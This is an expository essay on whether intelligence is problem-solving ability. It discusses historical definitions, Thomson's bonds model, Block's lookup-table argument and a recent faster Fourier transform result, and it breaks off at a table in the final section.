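# Defining intelligence as problem-solving ability, and whether choosing problems is part of it

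## The definition and the terms it uses

Many psychologists and computer scientists define intelligence as the ability to solve problems. Psychologists were using versions of this definition before the First World War, when they built the first intelligence tests. Artificial intelligence researchers worked from much the same idea in the 1950s, when they began to write programs that played chess and solved puzzles. The definition is incomplete, because two people who accept it can still disagree about what a solver must be able to do. One may think that a large enough collection of ready procedures makes a solver intelligent, while the other insists that the solver work out new procedures, or at least learn. Some would also require the solver to want something, or to judge which problems are worth the effort. Much of the debate comes from people who built machines, because an engineer can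 give a machine one of these abilities without the others.

### The main forms of the definition

The German psychologist William Stern gave one of the oldest versions still in use. Heinemann (2023) recounts in *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts* that Stern introduced the intelligence quotient, a child's mental age divided by actual age, in a 1912 book on testing schoolchildren. In the English translation, *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* (1914), Stern defined intelligence as a "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". He excluded feeling and will from it, setting intelligence "over against the emotive and volitional nature of an individual".

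In *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann trace the same idea through later psychology. In a 1937 book on aptitude testing, Walter Bingham kept the part of Stern's definition about problems and dropped the part about the conditions of life, which left the ability "to solve new problems". In the 1990s, fifty-two intelligence researchers signed a public statement that listed problem solving along with reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning.

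Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, refers to "hard" problems where Stern and Bingham referred to "new" ones. In *Intelligence*, a short section of *The Society of Mind*, he takes the word to mean what people usually mean by it, "the ability to solve hard problems". An imagined critic objects that coral animals build structures larger than the pyramids. Minsky replies that no individual bird discovers how to fly and no beaver figures out how to build a dam, because each uses a procedure that evolution supplied. Evolution did find those procedures, but people also use "intelligence" to stress speed, and evolution is too slow for anyone to call it intelligent. So an animal that gets the right result has solved a problem only if it worked out how. Minsky adds that intelligence is our name for whichever of these mental processes we do not yet understand, so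 the term would cover less as psychology advances. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, since a person's ability to solve hard problems does not go away when somebody explains it.

Hambrick and colleagues go further than any of these writers and call problem solving the essence of intelligence. They define a problem as a goal that is not immediately attainable. They adopt the psychologist John Anderson's view that human thinking always aims at some goal, and infer that all cognitive activity is problem solving. On their account, intelligence reflects how efficiently and effectively a person performs all cognitive activity, so they conclude that intelligence is problem-solving ability. They count even the Stroop task, in which people read colour words printed in ink of a conflicting colour ("red" in green ink), as problem solving, because the reader has to keep a goal in mind.

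The argument's breadth weakens the definition. A literate adult who reads the word "red" reaches the goal almost at once, using a skill practised since childhood, so the task is hardly a problem by the chapter's own definition. If it counts as one anyway, so does every other mental act, and the definition no longer separates intelligence from thinking in general.

The claim that intelligence is problem-solving ability can also be tested against data. Psychologists in Europe study "complex problem solving" with small simulated worlds. In the best known, Tailorshop, a person runs a clothing manufacturer for twelve simulated months, setting prices, hiring workers, buying advertising and seeing the results. If the claim were true, scores on such tasks should track intelligence test scores closely. Hambrick and colleagues report that a 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues pooled 47 studies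 and found a correlation of 0.43. For simulations that involve managing several complex systems, the correlation was 0.72 after correction for measurement error. Stadler and colleagues concluded that intelligence and complex problem solving are distinct. Hambrick and colleagues answer that a fairer test would extract a general factor from many different simulations and compare it with the general factor from many ability tests. They predict that the two factors would correlate very highly. The existing correlations support a large overlap between intelligence and complex problem solving, but not the claim that they are the same thing.

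### What a problem is

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest problem-solving programs, defined "problem" precisely enough to program. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), stating a problem means specifying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. A solver has a problem when it can test for a solution but its generator does not immediately produce one.

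One example of a problem is finding a factor of 91, meaning a whole number from 2 to 90 that divides 91 with no remainder. There are 89 candidates, and the test for each is to divide 91 by it. A generator that counts upwards produces 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which all fail, and then 7, which passes because 7 × 13 = 91. Generating and testing candidates like this is called *search*. A slightly better generator skips 4 and 6, because 2 has already failed and any number divisible by 4 or 6 is also divisible by 2. It reaches 7 on the fourth try.

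A solver who is good with numbers might do better still by noticing that 91 is 100 − 9. That is 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. The rule is to take the next square number above the target and check whether the gap between them is also a square. This is a *heuristic*, which guides search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. It works for 91 but fails to find the factors of 85 (5 × 17), because the gap between 85 and 100 is 15, which is not a square.

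Counting upwards through the possible divisors, by contrast, always finds a factor if the number has one, however long it takes. A *method* is a procedure that solves every problem of some class when a solver follows it, and a solver's *stock of methods* is the set of methods it can already apply. People who remember that 7 × 13 is 91 have no problem in Newell and Simon's sense. Those who learned at school to try one divisor after another have a method and need only the patience to apply it. A child who has learned neither has to find a way, and the definitions begin to differ over this child's case.

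Newell and Simon offered their account as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for something unknown, or recognise it when it turns up. Their answer is that a solver can know how to test for a solution before finding one. Chess players know exactly what checkmate is, but no player or machine can generate winning strategies directly, so they generate moves and judge them by rough measures that are often wrong. Because computing time is scarce, Newell and Simon hold that intelligence lies in arranging the search so that good candidates come early, which their lecture describes as "making wise choices of what to do next".

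Those choices are all made within one problem. They determine which number to try or which move to examine, but somebody has already chosen factoring 91 as the problem. Newell and Simon wrote that how a system gets its space of candidates was still a question on the frontier of research.

### What others would add

Editors have twice asked large groups of psychologists to define intelligence. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators, and in 1986 Sternberg and Detterman gathered those of twenty-four in *What Is Intelligence?*. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, some of the 1921 definitions covered only knowledge and cognition, while others included qualities such as perseverance. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human abilities*, report that the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to one's surroundings were prominent in 1921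 and remained important in 1986, along with metacognition (understanding and controlling one's own thinking). Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, remark that two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions. In computer science, a survey from about twenty years ago, cited by Aguilera Briones (2026) in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, collected more than seventy.

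Most of the variety comes down to four things that a writer may or may not add to bare success at solving problems.

Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it requires finding new methods. In 1984 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys defined intelligence as a person's entire repertoire of acquired intellectual skills and knowledge, together with habits of learning and generalising. His definition fully counts what a person can already do. Gignac and Szodorai instead define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal, and they class success at familiar tasks, however impressive, as achievement or expertise.

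In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, the 1921 symposium, Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn and complained that Stern's wording put too much stress on problems. He thought that animals that learn only by trial and error deserve some credit. He also pointed out that the tests then in use had never covered only problem solving. Vocabulary and arithmetic items "call for little ingenuity" and show mainly what a person has already learned. Such items measure *skill*, which is how well someone performs a task now. Colvin hoped to infer from them something closer to *learning efficiency*, which is how much new skill a person gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The AI researcher François Chollet later defined intelligence as that efficiency alone.

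Stern had excluded the will from intelligence, but several contributors to the 1921 symposium included it. Thurstone divided intelligence into the capacity to hold back an instinctive response, the capacity to rework that response in imagination, and the volitional capacity to carry out the result. He observed that people with plenty of restraint and analytical power but little drive may be "socially quite ineffective". Thorndike defined intellect as the power of good responses from the point of view of truth, and doubted that psychologists should spend much time separating it sharply from interest in mental activity, carefulness or persistence. *Motivation* is the general name for what makes a solver pursue a goal. It includes having a goal, making an effort, and valuing one goal above another, which these writers did not distinguish.

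Choosing problems is the least common element of definitions of intelligence. *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (Sternberg, 1984) gives the closest well-known definition, in which intelligent behaviour includes selecting environments relevant to one's life, as well as adapting to them and shaping them. On this account, a person who leaves a job that wastes their abilities shows intelligence, and presumably a person who drops an unpromising line of work does too.

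"Choosing a problem" is ambiguous. Suppose a teacher hands out the numbers 85, 91 and 97 and asks for a factor of any one of them. A pupil who skips 97 because it looks prime (it is) has chosen well among problems that someone else posed. This is *problem selection*. Another pupil notices that the trick with squares worked for 91 but failed for 85, and asks which numbers it works for. This is *problem finding*, which means noticing or formulating a problem that no one has posed. A person might be good at one and poor at the other. Neither is quite the same as taking up a *subproblem*, such as working out whether 7 divides 91, which matters to the solver only as a step towards something else.

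The table below sorts eight definitions by these four parts. One is from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet's definition is abridged.

| Definition | New methods | Learning | Motivation | Choosing problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 1914: adaptability to new problems | yes | not stated | excluded | not stated |
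| Thurstone, 1921: restraining, reworking and carrying out a response | yes | not stated | yes | not stated |
| Humphreys, 1984: repertoire of acquired skills and knowledge | not required | yes, mostly as past learning | not stated | not stated |
| Sternberg, 1984: purposive adaptation to, shaping and selection of environments | not stated | not stated | in part (purpose) | in part (environments) |
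| Minsky, 1986: ability to solve hard problems | yes | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007: achieving goals in many environments | not required | not stated | in part (goals) | not stated |
| Chollet, 2019: efficiency in acquiring skills | yes | yes | not stated | not stated |
| Gignac and Szodorai, 2024: maximal capacity to achieve novel goals | yes | as one ability among many | excluded | not stated |

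Some of these entries are judgement calls. Minsky's "yes" for new methods is based on his discussion of the beaver rather than on his six-word definition. Gignac and Szodorai use the word "maximal" to exclude motivation, since they want to know what people can do at their best rather than what they usually do. They remark in a footnote that human programmers set an AI system's goals, but their definition does not settle whether choosing one's own goals would count as part of intelligence.

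One of the criteria in Aguilera Briones is that a definition should take an explicit position, either way, on autonomous goal-setting. Without one, a judge cannot tell whether a performance that somebody else prompted is enough to meet the definition. If Aguilera Briones is right, each of the many "not stated" entries in the last column marks a defect in the definition.

### What a definition is for

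Choosing among these definitions is harder because people want them for different purposes. Minsky wanted only to follow ordinary usage. He wrote that an author's job is to use words as other people do, and that it is unwise to define an old, vague word strictly. Psychologists who build tests need something they can measure. Edwin Boring took the most extreme position in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), arguing that measurable intelligence is simply what intelligence tests test, at least until further observation allows a better definition. Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale.

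Terman himself was interested in explanation. He adopted the educational psychologist Ernst Meumann's objection to Stern that the term "adaptability" does not indicate which kinds of adaptation are worth more. Meumann proposed establishing what tasks require of intelligence and then analysing the mental functions that meet those requirements. Newell and Simon's account of search is an explanation of this kind for tasks that have a clear test.

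The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out a way to compare definitions that serve science. Carnap was trying to define probability, and he called the job *explication*: replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. An explication is neither true nor false, in his view. It is more or less satisfactory, by four criteria. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, sets them out and applies them to intelligence:

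- *Similarity to usage.* The new concept should fit most cases in which people used the old one. Biologists could exclude whales from the fish, but nobody could define intelligence as speed over 100 metres.
- *Exactness.* The rules for applying the concept should be precise enough to tie it to other scientific concepts, as physicists tied temperature to the motion of molecules.
- *Fruitfulness.* The concept should help scientists to state general laws. Carnap mentions psychological measures with exact test procedures that psychologists dropped because the scores connected with nothing else.
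- *Simplicity.* This matters least, and mainly breaks ties.

Chen tests six definitions against these criteria, including intelligence as complex problem solving, which gets full marks for simplicity. It is weakest on exactness. Mice run mazes quickly and slime moulds can find the shortest path through one, yet nobody would rank them as more intelligent than a slower human, so the definition needs the word "complex" to exclude easy problems. But there is no accepted measure of complexity, and a problem that is complex for one solver may be trivial for another. The word "hard" in Minsky's definition has the same problem.

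Stern's "new" works somewhat better, because it refers explicitly to what a particular solver has met before. The difficulty is then in checking whether a problem is new to that solver. A psychologist can give a child a kind of puzzle the child has never seen, but when an AI system has been trained on a large part of the internet, as Chen notes, it is often unclear whether the test items were in the training data.

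Chen also objects that the definition doesn't match how people use the word "intelligence". A person inside a powerful robot can solve more problems than the same person outside it, but is no more intelligent. This objection seems the weaker one, since anyone comparing two solvers can give them the same body and tools. Chen prefers a definition based on predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions.

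### When the choice of definition matters

For measuring people, the dispute over how to define intelligence is partly a dispute about a word. McNemar (1964) observed that tests of general intelligence based on different definitions correlate about as highly as the random error in each test allows. He inferred that they measure the same thing and that "definitions can be more confusing than enlightening". The likely reason is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern that Charles Spearman reported in 1904 and psychologists have replicated ever since. In Spearman's own data, marks in different subjects and a test of pitch discrimination all correlated positively, at between 0.40 and 0.83. When abilities correlate like this, a person's rank depends little on which of them a test-builder includes in the definition.

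McNemar's argument applies only to tests of what people can do when asked, not to definitions that include what people do unasked. Those definitions would change the ranking. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between measured intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity.

A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. Engineers have built programs specifically to solve intelligence-test items, and a high score from such a program is no evidence that it can do anything else. Aguilera Briones examined a common claim in public debate, that current AI systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check this claim against different families of definition, and the answer depended on the definition. The evidence supported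 the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It also did not support the claim under definitions based on the range of abilities that psychologists test in people, where the systems had a very uneven profile, strong on knowledge and weak on storing long-term memories. Definitions based on replacing human workers gave no clear answer.

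Working alone, Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions, and AI systems have improved considerably since 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold. The disagreement among the verdicts does not depend on how capable the systems were, because every family of definitions was applied to the same evidence.

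## Intelligence as a stock of methods

The most permissive definitions of intelligence, such as Lloyd Humphreys's, count whatever a solver can already do as part of its intelligence. If they are right, a solver becomes more intelligent by adding to its stock of methods, even if it never finds one for itself. A fair amount of evidence about people supports this view.

### What experts and test-takers know

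Much of the difference between an expert and a novice lies in what the expert knows. In chess experiments from 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master put back most of the pieces and a beginner only a few. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did little better than the beginner. The master's advantage came from recognising patterns, learned in great number, that turn up in real games, rather than from a better memory in general.

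Intelligence tests also measure knowledge. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished two abilities that they measure. *Fluid* ability is the ability to reason, plan and solve abstract problems, and a typical test of it is to continue a number series. *Crystallised* ability is the breadth and depth of the knowledge a person has acquired from their culture, at school and elsewhere, and testers usually measure it by vocabulary. In a textbook chapter titled *Intelligence*, the psychologists Oliver Wilhelm and Ulrich Schroeders treat both abilities as indispensable in intelligence tests, want the word "intelligence" to cover both, and report that the two are the best predictors of success in education and at work. They trace the habit of separating them to Alfred Binet, who in 1904 distinguished measuring intelligence directly from judging it by the sum of what a person has learned.

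However, the same chapter reports that fluid ability has a stronger relation to performance across the whole range of tests than any other broad ability psychologists distinguish. Wilhelm and Schroeders advise anyone who can use only one task to choose a fluid one. So the tests partly measure knowledge, but a person's score on abstract puzzles predicts the rest of their scores better than their score on knowledge tests does.

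Whether a task calls for fluid ability depends, however, on which methods the solver already has. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a program of about 960 lines that looks for keywords in a question, uses them to classify it, and applies a ready rule. For a number series, the program checks for an arithmetic progression, a geometric progression, a Fibonacci series or another kind that test-writers favour, then works out the next term. It averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100. It did well on tests full of mathematics and patterns and badly on those that depend on language and general knowledge, with two scores around 60. People rewrote most of the questions into a format the program could read, and on picture questions it received the average score from guessing.

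A number series tests fluid intelligence in someone who has to work out what the pattern might be. For this program it is closer to a vocabulary test, because its programmers had already supplied the likely patterns. A very small stock of methods was enough for a nearly average score. A person with the same score can do far more than the program, but a defender of the stock view can reasonably reply that the person has a far larger stock and that the tests sampled only a small part of it.

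### Thomson's many small abilities

The British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that mental tests can correlate positively without a single underlying ability. Spearman had explained the correlations by a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on every test. If his explanation is right, people's many methods are mostly the products of one ability, which would be a problem for the stock view.

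Thomson began in 1916 with a dice example in which two totals correlate because some of the same dice count towards both. He later replaced the dice with "bonds", each a small part of whatever lets a person succeed at a test. He left open what a bond is. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a critical history of the dispute, quotes a list of what he had in mind, from inherited genes to "skills we have practiced, little habits of thought we have formed".

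Suppose that the mind contains *N* bonds, all independent of one another and equally important. The first test draws on each bond with probability *p*₁, the second with probability *p*₂, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds that the test draws on. The expected correlation follows in a few steps:

- The first test draws on about *p*₁*N* bonds. If each adds one unit of variance, scores on this test have a variance of *p*₁*N*. Scores on the second have a variance of *p*₂*N*.
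- Any given bond has a probability of *p*₁*p*₂ of entering both tests, so the tests share about *p*₁*p*₂*N* bonds. Only the shared bonds make the two scores vary together, and the covariance is therefore *p*₁*p*₂*N*.
- A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Here that is *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*), which simplifies to √(*p*₁*p*₂).

With 1,000 bonds and shares of 0.36 and 0.49, the tests draw on about 360 and 490 bonds and have about 176 in common. The correlation is √(0.36 × 0.49) = 0.42.

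Spearman's theory can produce the same figure. If the first test correlates 0.6 with *g* and the second 0.7, and they have nothing else in common, they correlate 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with each other. The correlations with *g*, 0.6 and 0.7, are the square roots of 0.36 and 0.49.

Random draws from a pool of bonds also produce the pattern that Spearman used to check for a general factor. He looked for equal products throughout a table of correlations. If a third test has a share of 0.25 and a fourth has a share of 0.64, the first and third correlate 0.30 and the second and fourth 0.56, while the first and fourth correlate 0.48 and the second and third 0.35. The product of each pair of correlations is 0.168, and a single factor would produce the same equality.

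Cattell, a former pupil of Spearman's, later remembered feeling "something near panic" when he learned of Thomson's result. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) credits Thomson with seeing as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. Bartholomew and two colleagues later fitted the bonds model in *Measuring mental capacity* and concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply very different things about how the brain works. Correlations between tests therefore can neither establish nor refute the stock view.

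Tredoux's main objection is that Thomson assumed what needed explaining. Chance alone does not make tests correlate. If verbal and spatial tests drew on separate pools of bonds, a verbal test would not correlate with a spatial one. The formula works only because every bond can contribute to any test, and something that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability. On this view, Thomson divided *g* into *N* pieces rather than eliminating it. Thomson resented the suggestion and insisted that the causes behind the factors form "an inextricable tangle".

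The objection damages the stock view less than it damages Thomson's theory, because someone who thinks general ability is a large collection of separate pieces can accept that the pieces are useful everywhere. It is harder for them to explain how the mind uses the pieces together. As Tredoux points out, the steps of a complex problem depend on one another, so adding more bonds will not solve it. The mind has to order the steps and combine the results, and a sum of independent bonds leaves this out. One could add rules for choosing and combining methods to the stock as further methods, but then the stock would no longer be the uniform pool that the derivation requires.

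Two prominent defenders of *g* raised other objections. Arthur Jensen thought the theory too vague to refute directly, which is fair, because Thomson said little about what a bond is. Eysenck (1987) thought findings on reaction times made the theory unlikely. That evidence seems less damaging, because by Thomson's formula even a very simple reaction task should correlate somewhat with reasoning tests if it draws on any bonds at all.

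In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which keeps Thomson's idea that tests correlate because they share processes but drops his assumption of a uniform pool. Some processes are specialised for, say, words or shapes, and only a few kinds of test use them. Others are executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Nearly every test needs some of these, and tests correlate mainly because they share them.

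Thomson added the bonds up, so a strong one could make up for a weak one, but in process overlap theory a weak executive process limits performance however good the specialised processes are. Suppose solving a verbal puzzle requires an executive step that someone manages half the time and a verbal step that they manage nine times in ten. They solve 45 per cent of such puzzles (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), and perfect verbal ability would raise this only to 50 per cent.

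Kovacs and Conway regard *g* as a summary of test scores, with no single ability behind it. Thomson suggested much the same in 1950, when he compared factors to a cost-of-living index. This partly supports the stock view, because a general faculty is no longer needed to explain the correlations between test scores. But people do not learn to keep a goal in mind the way they learn long division. If their process overlap theory is right, general ability has many parts, and the most widely useful of them are not learned methods.

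### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a solver that has an answer ready for every occasion. He argued that it has no intelligence at all, although it should be very intelligent if intelligence is a stock of methods. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, but Block's version became the standard one.

Block was attacking a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block speaks of a capacity because a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid, could reply sensibly even if they never do. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

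Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour, because people type at a limited speed and there are only so many strings they can type in that time. A huge team of programmers goes through all of them and stores in the machine those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A tidier version stores a branching tree, with a single reply for each point that the conversation can reach.

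Block's argument then runs:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The second step holds if we grant that the table could exist. Pruss (2024) illustrates this with Alice, a typical person who wins the imitation game about half the time against other people. A machine that stored Alice's answer to every possible sequence of questions would do as well as she does.

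The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third step. Block thinks this step is obvious once we know how the machine works, since it only matches sentences and copies out the next one. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". To show that our ordinary concept of intelligence works this way, Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. People stop admiring his chess once they learn of the trick.

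Block admits to having no full account of what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. The argument doesn't need a full account, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive, even if we had no better one. The argument excludes only one very simple kind of process, so Martians who reasoned quite differently from humans could still be intelligent.

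The table is an extreme case of a stock, and an unusual one because each entry deals with only one situation rather than a whole class of them. The table therefore has to be very large. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts 20 turns. The first turn needs 1,000 stored replies. Any of 1,000 remarks may follow each of those, so the second turn needs a million replies and the third a billion. The twentieth turn alone needs 10⁶⁰. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so storing one entry per atom would take about ten billion Earths.

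Real conversation offers far more than 1,000 options. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour-long test. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly using the 10,000 most common words. That allows about 10³⁶⁷ messages per turn, and an hour of fifty exchanges would need a table with well over 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

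### Could such a table exist?

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation any memorising machine could sustain. Even if every smallest possible region of space held one bit, the universe would store fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, and stricter estimates run from 10⁹⁰ to 10¹²⁰. Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, so each added character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute, the possible conversations outnumber the bits the universe could store.

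Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation by accounting for the speed of light, since a machine that has to answer within seconds can't use a store the size of the universe. A machine with a radius of one mile that packed a terabit into each cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds. The 20-turn table above fits inside the universe only because its judge has so few remarks to choose from.

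These calculations are convincing, but they do not refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be conceivable. A definition of intelligence should state what intelligence is, so a case that physics rules out can still show that the definition is wrong. Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit inside a head, though his argument does not depend on this. According to Shieber, current physics excludes that possibility, because the limit on how much information a region can hold does not depend on how finely matter divides.

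On this reply, sensible conversation and intelligence are different things, but in our universe they go together. According to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot hold that Turing never claimed more than that. This is enough for many purposes, and it may be enough for science too, if a definition is an explication in Carnap's sense and scientists judge it by its usefulness. Block anticipated this defence and answered that nobody had given any reason to expect useful theories from a definition in terms of sensible replies. His answer has some force, because explaining how people converse requires describing the process, which the definition leaves out.

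### Requiring compact storage

A second reply is to change the definition so that it excludes the table. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this with Block in 1978, drawing on Newell and Simon's idea that the task of intelligence is to keep search from growing exponentially. *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek, 1997) develops a version based on storage, in which a machine must pass the test and also have a compressed representation of the subject. In Shieber's version, the capacity for sensible replies is enough for intelligence if the storage it needs does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

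Factoring shows why compactness might matter. A table that gives a factor for every number up to a million has about a million entries and doesn't cover the next number. Trying one divisor after another is a single short procedure that a child can learn, and it also works for numbers that no table includes. The procedure is compact because it uses something that all the cases have in common.

Sanghi and Dowe connect this with induction, the drawing of general theories from particular data. By one formal standard, the best theory is the one that gives the shortest message when the message must state the theory and then use it to encode the data. A law of motion is better than a bare list of planetary positions by this standard, because the law plus a few corrections takes up much less room. Sanghi and Dowe observe that when people name great thinkers, they tend to choose those who found theories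 of this kind, such as Newton and Darwin.

Block objects that anyone who adds the condition has given up the original definition, because it no longer concerns behaviour alone. Shieber accepts this but denies that the condition is an arbitrary patch. He argues that it is a precise way of requiring that the machine has not simply memorised its replies.

Shieber also argues that a judge can establish compactness without looking inside the machine. If a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well in at least three quarters of 100 randomly chosen conversations is about 1 in 500. For 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that keeps passing therefore almost certainly copes with a large share of all possible conversations, and no physical store could hold that many separate replies. Human judges do not choose conversations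 at random, so a table of replies restricted to popular topics would do better than these odds imply, though a judge could expose it by changing the subject.

Block's other objection is a dilemma about what it means to avoid an explosion. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass a test, a trimmed version of the table might qualify. Block suggests trimming it by, for example, limiting the vocabulary to 850 words or having the machine imitate an Aunt Bertha who rambles on without listening. If the machine has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail, because our mental processes may cope only with problems of limited size.

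McDermott has a good answer to the suggestion about trimming the table. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. The full table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give. A programmer can replace all those branches with one rule that stores the name and repeats it when the judge asks. But then the machine uses a method, and a programmer who keeps making such replacements until the table fits into a real computer will have written an ordinary, though very sophisticated, conversational program. There is no reason to assume in advance that such a program must be as stupid as the table.

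Under the compactness condition, performance is not all that matters, but most of the stock view is unchanged. Intelligence can still be a stock of methods, though not a stock of answers, so a program could meet the condition even if its designers had supplied every method and it never learned anything more.

### Crediting the author

Many people first react to Block's machine by thinking that the conversation is intelligent but the intelligence belongs to whoever wrote the table. Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and the others can name that programmer. The machine differs from a two-way radio only in that its programmers wrote their replies before the judge asked anything.

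This seems to imply that no machine could have intelligence of its own, since human beings design every machine. Block replies that designers who build in general principles of learning and problem solving do not think of each thing the machine will say. The intelligence is then the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child, however much the parents did to produce it.

However, the appeal to the author cannot be the whole explanation. In a footnote, Block imagines that the table came into existence by a cosmic accident and so has no author. He says the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

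McDermott argues from the other direction that we cannot simply assume the table is unintelligent. If a vast team of writers had acted out every conversation, the table would in effect be a recording of their minds, and they would unsurprisingly get the credit. But suppose that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Another program could automatically transform it, step by step, into a lookup table that gives the same replies. Programmers routinely speed up software by computing results in advance, and no person thinks up the replies in the process. McDermott concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program.

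A defender of Block can reply that working out the table means computing what the model would say in every possible conversation. The model then replaces the writers, and the table is still a record of thinking done elsewhere. This seems right about where the replies came from, but it depends on distinguishing a program that works out a reply from one that retrieves a reply worked out earlier. The two behave alike, so anyone who draws that distinction has accepted Block's conclusion that the process matters.

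Giving the credit to the author also means that a right answer is not enough, and that its origin matters. Minsky reasoned the same way about beavers, crediting evolution for their dams. Applied strictly, though, this principle would deny people most of their intelligence, since they learn nearly all their methods from others. A pupil can divide 40,803 by 203 and get 201 using a centuries-old procedure learned at school. The pupil deserves credit for the answer, though not for the method, because the teacher never worked out that particular sum. In the case of the table, a person or program had to work out every reply beforehand.

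## Applying a known method and finding a new one

Phones and hospital scanners constantly compute Fourier transforms, using methods their makers supplied. A few mathematicians have spent years looking for faster methods that nobody has found yet. Most people would say that only the mathematicians need intelligence, although the phones and scanners solve problems too.

### A faster Fourier transform

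A Fourier transform takes a series of measurements, such as the air pressure of a sound at 1,024 successive moments, and calculates how much of each frequency the sound contains. There are as many frequencies as measurements, and the amount of each is a weighted sum of all the measurements. Computing these amounts one at a time takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 multiplications, or *n*² for *n* measurements.

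In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much quicker method, the fast Fourier transform. It separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and joins the results. Transforming two halves of 512 directly takes 2 × 512² = 524,288 multiplications, and joining them adds only about 1,024 operations, so a single split nearly halves the work. The method keeps splitting until, after ten rounds, each piece is a single measurement and needs no transforming. The joining then takes ten rounds of about 1,024 operations, or about 10,240 altogether. In general, the work for *n* measurements grows as *n* log *n*, where log *n* is the number of times that *n* can be halved.

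A chip can follow this method, but to find a better one, a solver has to search among procedures rather than numbers. A candidate passes the test if someone can prove that it gives the right transform for every *n* and that the number of steps it takes grows more slowly than *n* log *n*.

For sixty years, mathematicians lowered the constant in front of *n* log *n* but not the rate itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a method that lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of no practical value for now, and wondered whether larger improvements would follow. Within weeks, outside contributors found larger savings, and Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, lowered the exponent to about 0.99698. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the exponent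 can be brought arbitrarily close to ½.

| Method | Exponent on log *n* | Growth term for 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sums (*n*²) | – | 1,048,576 |
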